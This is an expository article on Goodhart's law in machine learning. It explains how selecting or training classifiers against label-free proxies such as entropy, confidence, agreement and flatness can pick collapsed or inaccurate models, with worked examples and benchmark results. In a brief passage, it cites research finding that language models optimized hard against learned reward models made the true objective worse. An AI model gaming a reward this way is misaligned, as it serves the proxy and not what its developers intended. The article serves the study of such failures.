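# Goodhart effects when label-free accuracy proxies are used to select or train models

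## Label-free proxies and their three uses

Engineers usually judge a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into fixed categories, by its accuracy, the share of inputs it classifies correctly. Measuring accuracy requires correct labels, but these are often missing once a model is in use, and the inputs have often changed as well. People then fall back on label-free proxies for accuracy, which are numbers they can compute without the new labels, such as the model's average confidence. These proxies can track accuracy well among models that nobody has tuned to score highly on them, but they can fail badly once somebody selects or trains a model to score highly. Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law.

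Suppose developers train a neural network on labelled pictures from one camera to sort photographs into ten classes, including cat, dog and truck. They now need it to work on unlabelled pictures from a cheap webcam. The first camera's pictures come from the source domain and the webcam's pictures from the target domain, where a domain is a probability distribution over pairs of an input $x$ and a label $y$. The developers can learn the source distribution $p_s(x,y)$ from their labelled sample. They see only inputs from the target, drawn from $p_t(x)$, so they don't know $p_t(y\mid x)$, the probability of each label given the picture. Real benchmarks include similar cases. *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2022) uses a dataset that has a DSLR domain and a webcam domain.

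### Confidence, agreement and flatness

For picture $i$ the network outputs ten probabilities $p_{i1},\dots,p_{i10}$ that sum to one, and its answer is the class with the largest. Over $N$ target pictures, mean confidence and mean prediction entropy are

$$\text{confidence}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j p_{ij},\qquad \text{entropy}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{10}p_{ij}\log p_{ij}.$$

Entropy measures how widely the network spreads its probability across the ten classes. It is zero when one class has all the probability and $\log 10\approx 2.30$ when all ten share it equally. A picture with 0.91 on "cat" and 0.01 on each other class contributes an entropy of 0.50.

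An accurate network tends to put one large probability on the right class, so low entropy and high accuracy usually go together. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) tested this on small photographs with artificial damage such as noise and blur. Predictions with lower entropy had lower error rates, and heavier damage raised both the entropy and the loss, the penalty for wrong answers that training minimizes. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) uses the same relationship to estimate accuracy on unlabelled target data. The method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled source pictures below it equals the network's error rate on those pictures. The share of target pictures below the same threshold is the estimated target error. For example, if the network errs on 8% of source pictures, the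 threshold is set so that 8% of them fall below it. If 25% of target pictures fall below that threshold, the estimated accuracy is 75%. In experiments on image and text datasets, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

Agreement needs a second network $g$ beside the first network $f$, often one that differs only in the randomness of its training. With $\hat y_f(x)$ for the answer of $f$ and $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ equal to one when the bracket is true and zero otherwise,

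$$\text{agreement}(f,g)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[\hat y_f(x_i)=\hat y_g(x_i)\big].$$

In principle, the rate at which two networks disagree only loosely constrains their accuracy. If each network misclassifies a share $\varepsilon$ of the pictures, they can disagree on anything from none (they make identical mistakes) to $2\varepsilon$ (their mistakes never coincide). *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) recounts that, in practice, experimenters found disagreement close to $\varepsilon$. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) obtained this result by training one architecture twice on the same training set. They attribute it to calibration, meaning that the pooled probabilities from many such runs match the frequency of correct answers.

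For shifted data, the main evidence is *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022). When the target accuracy of many networks rises linearly with their source accuracy, the target agreement between pairs of networks also rises linearly with their source agreement, with nearly the same slope and intercept. Developers can fit the agreement line without target labels, then use it to estimate a network's target accuracy from its known source accuracy. The paper reports this pattern for a wide range of networks and benchmarks but explicitly does not claim that it always holds.

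Flatness concerns the network's weights $\theta$, the numbers that training adjusts. *Seeking Flat Minima with Mean Teacher on Semi- and Weakly-Supervised Domain Generalization* (2023) measures it by moving the weights a fixed distance $\gamma$ in random directions and averaging the change in the loss $L$:

$$F_\gamma(\theta)=\mathbb E_{\|\Delta\|=\gamma}\big|L(\theta+\Delta)-L(\theta)\big|.$$

A small value means a flat surface. Computing $L$ on the webcam pictures would take labels, so a label-free version looks at the outputs instead:

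$$F^{\text{out}}_\gamma(\theta)=\mathbb E_{\|\Delta\|=\gamma}\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_i)\,\|\,p_{\theta+\Delta}(x_i)\big),$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero for identical probabilities and grows as they separate. Yu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unsupervised Model Selection for Domain Adaptive Object Detection*, use a score of this form for networks that draw boxes around objects, with an extra term for how well the boxes still overlap.

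*Exploring Flat Minima for Domain Generalization with Large Learning Rates* (2023) gives the usual reason to expect flatness to help, which is that a change of domain shifts the loss surface much as a small change to the weights would, so a model that tolerates the weight change should also tolerate the new domain. On familiar kinds of data, *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) finds a consistent correlation between its flatness measure and the gap between training and test performance across several image architectures. The relationship seems weaker under domain shift. The flatness score of Yu and colleagues had an average correlation of 0.48 with true detection accuracy when they used it alone, and 0.67 when they added a second score for how well the features of each class line up across the two domains. Their theory gives reason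 to expect this, because flatness relates only to the first of the four terms whose sum bounds the target error of a slightly perturbed model: the change in target error that the perturbation causes, the source error, the distance between the domains and a constant.

### What unlabelled pictures cannot settle

Suppose the webcam delivers 10,000 pictures. In 7,000 the object is clear, and the network classifies 6,300 of these correctly. The other 3,000 show a small grey blur with four legs, and the network classifies all of them as cats. If the webcam is on a street where 80% of these blurs are cats and the rest are dogs, the network's accuracy is 87%. If it is beside a kennel where 80% are dogs and the rest are cats, accuracy is 69%. If the pictures are identical in both places, every label-free measure is also identical, including the network's confidence, entropy, output flatness and agreement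 with any second network. A method that estimates accuracy from such measures therefore gives the same estimate in both places, and that estimate is at least nine points off in one of them.

Comparing models without labels has the same problem. Suppose a second network matches the first on the clear pictures but answers "dog" to every blurred one. Its accuracy is 69% in the street and 87% at the kennel. No label-free ranking of the two networks is correct in both places.

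Garg and colleagues prove the general statement. Even with perfect knowledge of $p_s(x,y)$ and $p_t(x)$, one can determine the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier if and only if that knowledge leaves a single possible $p_t(y\mid x)$. One direction is immediate, since a known $p_t(y\mid x)$ lets one compute the error. For the other, take two classes, 0 and 1, and two candidates $p$ and $p'$ that both fit the data but differ on inputs that actually occur. Build a classifier that answers 0 wherever $p$ gives class 1 a higher probability than $p'$ does, and 1 wherever $p$ gives it a lower one. Its error under $p$ exceeds its error under $p'$ by

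$$\int \big|p(1\mid x)-p'(1\mid x)\big|\,p_t(x)\,dx>0,$$

although every observation is the same in the two cases.

Developers can estimate accuracy without target labels if they assume either covariate shift or label shift. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while $p(y\mid x)$ stays fixed, so a grey blur is as likely to be a cat in the webcam's pictures as in the source pictures. If the source data cover every kind of picture the webcam takes, the developers can estimate the model's error on the webcam's pictures by weighting each source error by $p_t(x)/p_s(x)$ and averaging. Label shift is the reverse assumption, that class frequencies change but each class looks the same as before. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes covariate shift as the common assumption of current estimation methods.

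The trouble is that the two can fit the same data and give different answers. In an example from Garg and colleagues, the source inputs form two overlapping bell curves, one per class, and in the target the relative weights of the bells have changed. Let the bells start with equal weight and let class 0's bell grow to 90%. A classifier that always answers 0 then has an error of 10% under label shift. Under covariate shift its error is higher, because in the overlap the old, more even class proportions still hold. (The paper claims that the two errors differ for every classifier, which is slightly too strong: with equal source weights and a cut halfway between the bells they coincide. The impossibility result needs only one classifier for which they differ.)

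More unlabelled data does not help. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) use a similar pair of worlds for classifiers that return a set of plausible labels. A label-free rule behaves identically in both worlds, even if it uses randomness, so a rule that is reliable for every class in both must return needlessly large sets in one of them. They note that this argument does not rule out guarantees under covariate shift, label shift or any other assumption that ties the target to the source. A proxy's success at tracking accuracy on a benchmark is therefore evidence about the shifts and models in that benchmark.

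### Reading, selecting and training

The second half of that condition matters because people use a proxy in three ways. The first is just to read it. Once the webcam network is finished, somebody computes its entropy or estimated accuracy and puts the number in a report or uses it to trigger an alarm. Garg and colleagues consider only this use, keeping their classifier fixed throughout. Reading the proxy doesn't introduce errors into it, though it may be wrong for other reasons.

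Developers may also use a proxy to select a model. To adapt the network to the webcam, they typically train it on labelled source data together with unlabelled target data, which is called unsupervised domain adaptation. In a hyperparameter search, they repeat this training under different settings, such as the learning rate (the size of each training step), and save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals during each run. A proxy that ranks the resulting models is called a validator. Musgrave and colleagues generated a million checkpoints from ten adaptation algorithms, with 100 random settings per algorithm on each task and 20 checkpoints per run. They point out that most papers in the field instead use oracle selection, choosing the checkpoint by its true target accuracy, which requires labels that a real user would not have.

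Keeping the last checkpoint instead of selecting one can also give a much less accurate model. When Yu and colleagues adapted one detector from computer-generated street scenes to real ones, its last checkpoint scored 28.35 out of 100 on the standard accuracy measure for detection, while its best scored 47.44.

In the third use, the proxy becomes the training objective. The method of Wang and colleagues uses gradient descent on certain weights to lower the entropy of the model's predictions on each batch of target data as it arrives. This is a form of test-time adaptation, which means updating a trained model on unlabelled data while it is in use.

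Each use requires the proxy to be more reliable than the one before. Estimating a single model's accuracy requires the proxy to be right about that one model, which nobody picked for its score. Selection requires it to be right about the top of a ranking, where models whose scores overstate their accuracy are concentrated. Training requires it to stay right across a sequence of models that ordinary supervised training might never have produced. The uses can be compared by optimization pressure, measured as the number of candidates in the search, the number of training steps, or the distance from the starting model.

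### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, encountered this problem in monetary policy. Around 1970, the Bank's economists estimated how much money people hold at given incomes and interest rates, and the relationship looked stable. The Bank used this finding as one argument for replacing direct limits on lending with control through interest rates. Within a couple of years, the relationship had broken down for broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits. Goodhart attributed much of this to the policy change itself, because banks that were now free to compete offered much higher interest on deposits. In a 1975 paper he remarked, partly as a joke, that a statistical pattern found in past data tends to break down when policymakers start using it to guide policy.

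Later evidence was consistent with this. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a 1986 Reserve Bank of Australia paper, cites a comparison of developed economies in which each country's targeted monetary aggregate related to the economy differently from the other aggregates. The more familiar wording of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, came later, and other writers have since split the law into several variants.

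Researchers observed the link between entropy and accuracy among models that were not selected or trained for their entropy. A search or training run then uses that link to pick or produce models of a different kind. This is the parallel with banking, even though a webcam classifier, unlike a bank, has no stake in its score.

### The classifier that always answers "cat"

A network computes a raw score for each class and converts the ten scores into probabilities. If the score for "cat" exceeds each of the other nine by a margin $m$ on every picture, the probability of "cat" is

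$$p_{\text{cat}}=\frac{1}{1+9e^{-m}}.$$

At $m=20$ this is about 0.00000002 below one, so confidence is essentially perfect. The entropy is about 0.0000004, which is effectively zero. A second network in the same state gives the same answer to every picture, so agreement is 100%. If the ten classes are equally common, accuracy is 10%.

Flatness also fails to expose the constant classifier, because the classifier's outputs are saturated. A small change to the weights that cuts the margin from 20 to 19 raises the shortfall from about two parts in a hundred million to about five. In an undecided network with ten equal scores, a change of the same size in the score for "cat" would move its probability from 0.10 to 0.23. Only a perturbation that removed most of the margin would disturb the constant classifier. Labels would expose it immediately, even if they were used only to measure the flatness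 of the loss. On a picture of a dog, the usual training loss is about 20 and changes by a full point when the margin does, but label-free flatness misses this change because it doesn't use the correct label.

Developers can catch a constant classifier by testing it on their labelled source pictures, since it gets 90% of those wrong too. But a network that can tell the two cameras apart, by a colour cast for instance, could label every source picture correctly and still label every webcam picture "cat". It would then have perfect source accuracy and perfect scores on all three target proxies. Musgrave and colleagues give this as the way entropy fails, with a model confidently putting every sample into one class. They note a similar weakness in a validator that rewards tight clusters of features, which scores high when all the target pictures fall into a single cluster.

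Wang and colleagues recognise that a model can take a shortcut on a single picture, minimizing entropy by putting all the probability on the likeliest class. They therefore optimize over whole batches, with weights that all the pictures share. This makes the shortcut harder to reach but does not remove it, because assigning every picture to the same class with full confidence also brings the batch's entropy to zero. Training can lead a model to this state, which researchers call collapse. Unlike the street and kennel examples, collapse does not require ambiguous pictures, and the network would be wrong even about dogs and trucks that anyone could recognise.

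## How picking the best-scoring model can pick a bad one

A collapsed network does harm only if developers select it. In a hyperparameter search, both the chance of selecting one and the benefit of searching depend on how many models they compare. A simple probability model shows both effects.

### When score and accuracy are jointly normal

Suppose the developers train $N$ models under independently drawn settings, score each with a validator and keep the one with the highest score. Model $i$ has true target accuracy $A_i$ and score $S_i$. Scale the scores so that they have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with higher scores better (entropy therefore enters with a minus sign). If accuracy and score are jointly normal with correlation $r$, accuracy splits into a part that the score reveals and a part that it does not:

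$$A_i=\mu+r\sigma S_i+\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\varepsilon_i .$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of accuracy, and $\varepsilon_i$ is standard normal noise independent of the score. The developers pick the largest $S_i$ and take whatever $\varepsilon_i$ comes with it, which averages zero. The expected accuracy of the pick is therefore

$$\mathbb E[A_{\text{pick}}]=\mu+r\sigma e_N,\qquad e_N=\mathbb E\big[\max(S_1,\dots,S_N)\big].$$

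The expected maximum $e_N$ is about 1.54 for 10 candidates, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. It grows roughly like $\sqrt{2\ln N}$, so each tenfold increase in the number of candidates raises it by less than the previous one.

Suppose models have a mean accuracy of 60% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the proxy's correlation with accuracy is $r=0.5$. The expected accuracy is 60% for a random model, 66.3% for the best-scoring of 100, and 68.1% for the best-scoring of 1,000. The most accurate of those 1,000 models would have an expected accuracy of 76.2%. Selecting by proxy score achieves a fraction $r$ of the gain from selecting by true accuracy, however many models there are.

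In this model, searching more candidates raises the expected accuracy if $r$ is positive. But with 100 candidates, roughly one search in twelve still selects one below 60% accuracy, because the noise term happens to be low.

### The optimizer's curse

The best-scoring model's estimated accuracy tends to overstate its true accuracy. Suppose the validator's estimate equals the true accuracy plus independent noise with mean zero. For $r$ to be 0.5, the noise needs a standard deviation of about 8.7 percentage points, which gives the estimates a standard deviation of 10. The best-scoring of 100 models then has an average estimated accuracy of 85.1% and an average true accuracy of 66.3%. With 1,000 models, these averages are 92.4% and 68.1%. The average gap between estimated and true accuracy is $\sigma e_N(1/r-r)$, which grows as more models are compared, even though each estimate is unbiased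 on its own.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They showed that decision analysts who estimate the value of several options and choose the highest estimate should expect disappointment because of the selection itself. If three options are equally valuable and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of one, the winning estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. This error shrinks slowly as the true values move apart and the choice depends more on real differences. When the true values are separated by one, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time, but the expected disappointment is still 0.54. The original paper printed this figure as 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) fixed in a *Correction*.

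A choice can thus be good even when the estimate of its value is too high. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, also describes the curse as an error in the naive estimate of a decision's value, which can occur even when the decision is sound.

Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which pull each one towards what was plausible beforehand. In the example above, the corrected estimate is $60+r^2(\text{estimate}-60)$, which lowers 85.1% to 66.3%. Applying the same correction to every candidate corrects the reported accuracy but doesn't change their order, so the same model is picked. The correction can change the pick only when some candidates have noisier estimates than others.

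Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this mechanism regressional Goodhart. In their simple model, the proxy equals the goal plus normally distributed noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise. They regard this as unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is the mildest of their four variants for a developer who only wants the best available model.

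### Adding a few collapsed models

The next example is an illustration with invented numbers. Keep everything as before, but let 0.1% of settings produce a collapsed model. A collapsed model outscores every ordinary one and has an accuracy of 1.5%, about what a constant answer earns when there are 65 equally common classes. The search returns an ordinary model only if none of its $N$ candidates has collapsed, which has probability $(1-p)^N$ with $p=0.001$. Hence

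$$\mathbb E[A_{\text{pick}}]=(1-p)^N(\mu+r\sigma e_N)+\big(1-(1-p)^N\big)\times 1.5 .$$

| Candidates $N$ | Expected accuracy without collapse | Chance of picking a collapsed model | Expected accuracy with collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 0.1% | 59.9% |
| 10 | 63.8% | 1.0% | 63.2% |
| 100 | 66.3% | 9.5% | 60.1% |
| 1,000 | 68.1% | 63.2% | 26.0% |

Expected accuracy peaks at 63.4% with 18 candidates. With 100 candidates, the search is barely better than training one model at random, and with 1,000 it is much worse. The winning score keeps rising throughout, so searching past 18 candidates is overoptimization in the strict sense, meaning that the proxy improves while the true objective gets worse.

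The loss in average accuracy comes from a minority of searches that fail badly. Nine out of ten developers who search 100 candidates get a model with about 66% accuracy, which is better than any smaller search would have given them, but the tenth gets a useless one. A developer who has run several successful searches of this size therefore has little evidence about whether the next will fail.

Any positive collapse rate eventually produces this reversal, because the gain from searching $N$ models grows like the square root of $\log N$, while the chance of including a collapsed model at first grows in proportion to $N$. Beyond some search size, further search lowers the selected model's expected accuracy. Cutting the collapse rate tenfold, to one setting in 10,000, makes that search size larger, but the best-scoring of 1,000 models would then have an expected accuracy of 61.8%, still more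 than six points below the figure without collapse.

Manheim and Garrabrant call this extremal Goodhart, where selection pushes into a region in which the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. This can happen in two ways. The relationship fitted to ordinary cases may be too simple, such as a straight line where the true curve bends outside the observed range. Or the relationship may change beyond some threshold, which they call a change in regime. Collapse is a change in regime, because accuracy rises by 2.5 points per standard deviation of score among ordinary models but is a constant 1.5% above the highest ordinary score.

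*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents, compares the two variants to interpolation and extrapolation, and concludes that the extremal one is harder to anticipate. The example supports this conclusion. Developers who trained 50 models and had target labels for all of them could estimate $r$ fairly well and correct for the optimizer's curse, but they would have a 95% chance of seeing no collapsed model.

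The remaining two variants are causal and adversarial. The causal variant arises when somebody intervenes on the proxy instead of choosing among existing cases, so it applies more to training against a proxy than to selection. The adversarial variant requires a second party with its own goals, which a hyperparameter search doesn't have.

### Light and heavy tails

A more general theory is based on how often the proxy makes very large errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the error. They mainly study language models trained on a reward learned from human ratings, but two of their theorems concern selection alone. These theorems describe what happens to the average $V$ among cases where $U$ exceeds a threshold $t$, as $t$ rises without limit.

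The answer turns on the upper tail of the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than every exponential:

$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{sx}\Pr(X>x)=\infty\quad\text{for all } s>0 .$$

Suppose $X$ and $V$ are independent. If $X$ meets a condition slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed, and $V$ has a sufficiently lighter tail, then in the limit the average $V$ among the selected cases returns to its average over all cases, so selection achieves nothing. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. If the tail of $X$ instead falls faster than every exponential and meets a mild regularity condition, and $V$ has no upper bound, the average $V$ among the selected cases grows without bound.

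A case with one extra unit of true value can reach the threshold with an error one unit smaller. If the error is standard normal, it exceeds 4 about 110 times as often as it exceeds 5, so at a threshold of 5 a case with $V=1$ is about 110 times as likely to pass as one with $V=0$, and this ratio grows as the threshold rises. If the tail of the error instead falls like $1/x^3$, the case with $V=1$ is only about twice as likely to pass at a threshold of 5, and about 3% more likely at a threshold of 100. At high thresholds, a heavy-tailed error therefore makes true value nearly irrelevant to which cases pass.

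Accuracy, unlike $V$ in the favourable theorem, has a ceiling. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) consider a goal distributed uniformly between 0 and 1 and a proxy that adds an independent, exponentially distributed error. As the selection threshold rises, the average goal value of the selected cases increases and then levels off, at which point the proxy and the goal are uncorrelated among those cases. They call this weak Goodhart, because further selection neither helps nor harms. In strong Goodhart, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top-scoring cases, which can happen when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's.

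The collapse example differs from all of these independent-error cases. If errors are independent and heavy-tailed, as in the theorem of Kwa and colleagues, the selected model's accuracy falls back to the average of all candidates, here about 60%. In the collapse example it falls towards 1.5%, because errors depend on accuracy and the models with the largest errors are also the least accurate.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) examines what happens when the proxy's error depends on the goal. If the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, the expected goal keeps rising with the selection threshold, whatever their covariance. The paper calls this case benign, although the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected cases shrinks to zero. The paper then constructs a power-law error that tends to be large when the goal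 is small. With this error, raising the threshold drives the expected goal to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter, the reverse of what the independent case would suggest.

Light-tailed errors are not enough protection if the errors depend on the goal $V$. Kwa and colleagues give an example where $V$ is standard normal and the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when $V$ lies between $-1$ and 1, and zero otherwise. The error is unbiased and light-tailed at every value of $V$. Yet almost all the cases that pass a high threshold come from the noisy middle band, so the average $V$ among them stays bounded as the threshold rises. (They give its limit as 0, but it should be 1, because higher values within the band pass more easily.) They suspect that errors depend on the goal in practice too, because the reward models they sampled looked light-tailed, yet earlier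 experiments had found that strongly optimizing reward models made the true objective worse.

These theorems do not transfer literally to label-free proxies. Confidence cannot exceed one and entropy cannot fall below zero, and a bounded quantity has no heavy tail in the technical sense. Selection also depends only on how the scores rank the models, and replacing entropy with its logarithm enormously stretches the bottom of the range without changing the ranking. It still matters which models get the highest scores. In the collapse example, if the threshold is set so that one ordinary model in 100 exceeds it, 9% of all the models above it have collapsed. That share rises to 50% when one ordinary model in 1,000 exceeds the threshold and 91% when one in 10,000 does, because raising the threshold excludes ordinary models but not collapsed ones.

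*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) measured how often optimizing a proxy becomes harmful, using small simulated decision problems where both the true reward and an imperfect proxy for it could be computed. In 19.3% of experiments, the true reward eventually fell below an earlier peak as the proxy was optimized harder. However, the proxies were random mixtures of reward functions, and none was equivalent to a classifier that confidently gives every input the same label.

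### Why a high rank correlation does not protect the pick

Researchers often summarize a validator by its Spearman correlation, which compares the ranking of models by score with their ranking by true accuracy and equals one when the two rankings match. In the collapse example, the correlation among ordinary models is about 0.483. Including the 0.1% of models that collapsed lowers it to about 0.478, a change too small to notice in a benchmark, even though those models determine which model is selected in most searches with 1,000 candidates.

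Improving the proxy on ordinary models hardly helps. Even if it ranked them perfectly, the model picked from 1,000 candidates would have an expected accuracy of only 29%, although the Spearman correlation over all models, including collapsed ones, would be about 0.994. The correlation can be this high when the pick is poor because it averages over every model, and the developers keep only the one with the highest score.

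A validator's scores can correlate well with accuracy even if its top-scoring model is a bad one. Musgrave and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which the scores match accuracy perfectly, except that the top score belongs to a model with 0% accuracy. To account for such cases, they use a weighted Spearman correlation, which gives more weight to models with either a high score or a high accuracy. In one of their adaptation tasks, the entropy validator had an ordinary correlation of 84.5 out of 100 but a weighted correlation of 24.7, because models with accuracies from 40% to 70% all had roughly the same score. In another task, a validator based on how cleanly the features cluster had an ordinary correlation of 58.5 and a weighted correlation of 0.0, and the least accurate models had the highest scores.

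The weighted measure catches failures that affect a sizeable group of high-scoring models but is much less sensitive to rare failures. In the collapse example, the collapsed models are 0.1% of all models, and their share of the total weight would be only two to three times that, or at most 0.3%.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that when a proxy's errors are thick-tailed, it can be counterproductive to keep a smaller fraction of candidates than $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$, where $\rho$ is the ordinary (not rank) correlation between proxy and goal. A correlation of 0.99 would justify keeping the top 14%, and keeping only the top 1% would require 0.99995. This is a rough guide for one class of errors, and keeping a much smaller fraction is safe when errors are normally distributed. But a developer cannot tell from the correlation alone which kind of errors the proxy has.

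### Related checkpoints and adaptive searches

The calculations so far treat candidates as independent draws, but in practice they rarely are. Checkpoints from one training run share their settings and much of their history. With 20 checkpoints per run, as in the benchmark of Musgrave and colleagues, 1,000 checkpoints come from only 50 runs. If the checkpoints within each run were nearly identical, the search would behave like one with 50 candidates. The chance of including a collapsed model would be 4.9% instead of 63.2%, and the expected accuracy would be 62.5% instead of 26.0%. In that case, counting checkpoints as independent overstates both the gain and the risk. But if long training tends to end in collapse, saving more late checkpoints raises the share of collapsed candidates, and a fixed rate of 0.1% understates the risk.

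The model also assumes that the developers draw all their settings in advance. Many searches are adaptive, meaning that each new setting depends on how the earlier ones scored. Adaptive search can do harm even when the only problem is random noise, so the reassuring half of the argument fails for these searches too.

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, demonstrated this with labelled data. They generated 1,000 datasets of 64 points each and trained a classifier on each, adjusting its hyperparameters step by step to reduce the cross-validation error. Cross-validation trains on part of the data, tests on the rest, and repeats this with different splits. Averaged over the datasets, the cross-validation error fell throughout, but the true error fell for about 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose. They call this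 over-fitting in model selection, by analogy with a model that fits noise in its training data.

The normal model has no such climb, probably because the search moves differently. Each independent draw is a new chance of finding a better model. A stepwise search, by contrast, first moves from a poor setting to a good one, guided mostly by real differences in performance. Near the true optimum those differences shrink, so chance features of the sample determine the direction, and almost any further step makes the model worse.

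Tuning more hyperparameters gives the search more ways to improve the selection criterion by fitting noise. Cawley and Talbot compared two versions of their classifier, one with a single scale for all input features and one with a separate scale for each. The flexible version includes the simple one as a special case, so with ideal tuning it could never do worse. But it was significantly better on only one of 13 standard datasets. On a heart-disease dataset, switching to the flexible version improved the selection criterion from 42.6 to 37.0 (lower is better) but raised the test error from 16.7% to 22.8%.

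They also conclude that a selection criterion's error should vary little from one sample to another, which applies to validators too. Whether the criterion is right on average matters little, because one that is wrong by the same amount for every model still ranks them perfectly. With labelled data, a larger validation set reduces the variation, and enlarging theirs from 64 to 256 points brought the chosen settings closer to the true optimum. More unlabelled pictures would likewise make each candidate's average entropy vary less, but they would not reveal a collapsed model.

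Adaptive search also makes collapse more dangerous, because once one setting has produced a collapsed model with an excellent score, the search proposes more settings like it. If the collapse rate among new proposals rises from 0.1% to 1%, 100 further candidates carry the same 63% risk of including at least one collapsed model as 1,000 independent candidates did at the original rate. The number of candidates then understates the optimization pressure, because it doesn't reflect which settings the search has favored.

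## What hyperparameter searches against label-free scores have selected

Morerio, Cavazza and Murino (2018) proposed tuning an adaptation method using prediction entropy on the target data, but tested this only on their own method. Saito, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Tune it the Right Way*, tested it on other methods. It worked well for some but selected nearly the worst available model for others.

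### Small searches by entropy

Saito and colleagues tuned one hyperparameter for each of four adaptation methods, trying four or five values. CDAN, an adversarial method, trains a second network to tell source pictures from target pictures, and trains the classifier to produce features that make the two hard to distinguish. Minimum class confusion (MCC) penalizes a classifier for dividing its probability between classes. Neighborhood clustering pulls similar target pictures together, and pseudo-labelling trains the classifier on its own confident predictions. Each run lasted 10,000 steps, and the search selected the checkpoint with the best score across all settings and saved steps. The accuracies are averages over three repetitions.

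The hardest tasks came from OfficeHome, a dataset of 65 kinds of object shown as art, clip art, product images and ordinary photographs. In these tasks, the target contained only some of the source's classes. When MCC adapted a network from photographs to art, the candidates' accuracy ranged from 53.7% to 72.0%, and the lowest-entropy model scored 53.8%. On the other two tasks, MCC's lowest-entropy models scored 40.4% (range 38.3% to 52.1%) and 62.0% (range 60.9% to 79.7%). With neighborhood clustering, the lowest-entropy model was within one percentage point of the best on all three tasks.

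Saito and colleagues think entropy works for clustering because that method keeps similar target images grouped together. The choice of hyperparameter may also matter. For MCC they varied a temperature, which divides the raw class scores before the method computes its penalty. At a higher temperature, the classifier must produce more extreme scores to reach the same penalty. The search therefore probably changed the models' confidence directly, whether or not it changed their accuracy.

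The largest failure was with DANN, an older adversarial method, again on the task from photographs to art. The lowest-entropy model was 35.1% accurate, while another model in the search reached 70.8%. A small simulation in the same paper illustrates the cause. The source data form two clusters, one per class, and the target data are a shifted copy of only one of them. Adversarial training makes the target features as a whole resemble the source features, which pushes part of the target onto the wrong class. The network then misclassifies many target points with high confidence. A network trained only on the source makes fewer mistakes but has higher entropy.

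The DANN search covered only five settings and their checkpoints, but bad models with low entropy were common enough for it to return one. In the earlier calculation, where collapse was rare, the risk of searching outweighed the benefit only once there were dozens of candidates.

### Soft neighborhood density

The model with 70.8% accuracy was the one that Saito and colleagues selected with their own score, soft neighborhood density (SND). This score measures how tightly the target pictures group together. It treats the predicted probabilities for picture $i$ as a vector and scales that vector to length one, giving $f_i$. With similarity $S_{ij}=f_i\cdot f_j$,

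$$P_{ij}=\frac{\exp(S_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(S_{ik}/\tau)},\qquad \text{SND}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j\neq i}P_{ij}\log P_{ij}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ is 0.05, low enough that dissimilar pictures have almost no effect. SND is an entropy over neighbouring pictures, whereas prediction entropy is over classes. It is high when each picture has many neighbours with nearly identical predictions. Saito and colleagues assume that target pictures close together share a class, so good adaptation should tighten these groups and bad adaptation should break them up. A higher SND is therefore supposed to be better.

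SND gave the best average results in their experiments on the Office and OfficeHome datasets:

| Model selected | Average accuracy, same classes in both domains | Average accuracy, fewer classes in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Worst candidate | 66.2% | 50.7% |
| Lowest error on held-out source pictures | 72.1% | 62.7% |
| Lowest prediction entropy | 72.8% | 60.1% |
| Highest SND | 74.6% | 66.0% |
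| Best candidate | 76.1% | 67.3% |

(The first column averages the paper's 16 individual results, because the averages printed in the paper differ from the recalculated ones by up to a point.) On two larger datasets, where the methods were less sensitive to their settings, the advantage was smaller: 65.8% for SND, 64.9% for entropy and 67.2% for the best candidates.

The choice of score can also change which adaptation method looks better. Saito and colleagues compared two methods for labelling every pixel of a street scene, ADVENT and AdaptSeg, using a standard measure of overlap with the correct regions. With oracle selection, ADVENT scored 43.6 and AdaptSeg 40.4. Selecting by SND narrowed ADVENT's lead, with scores of 40.2 and 39.5. Selecting by entropy put AdaptSeg ahead, 39.3 to 35.6.

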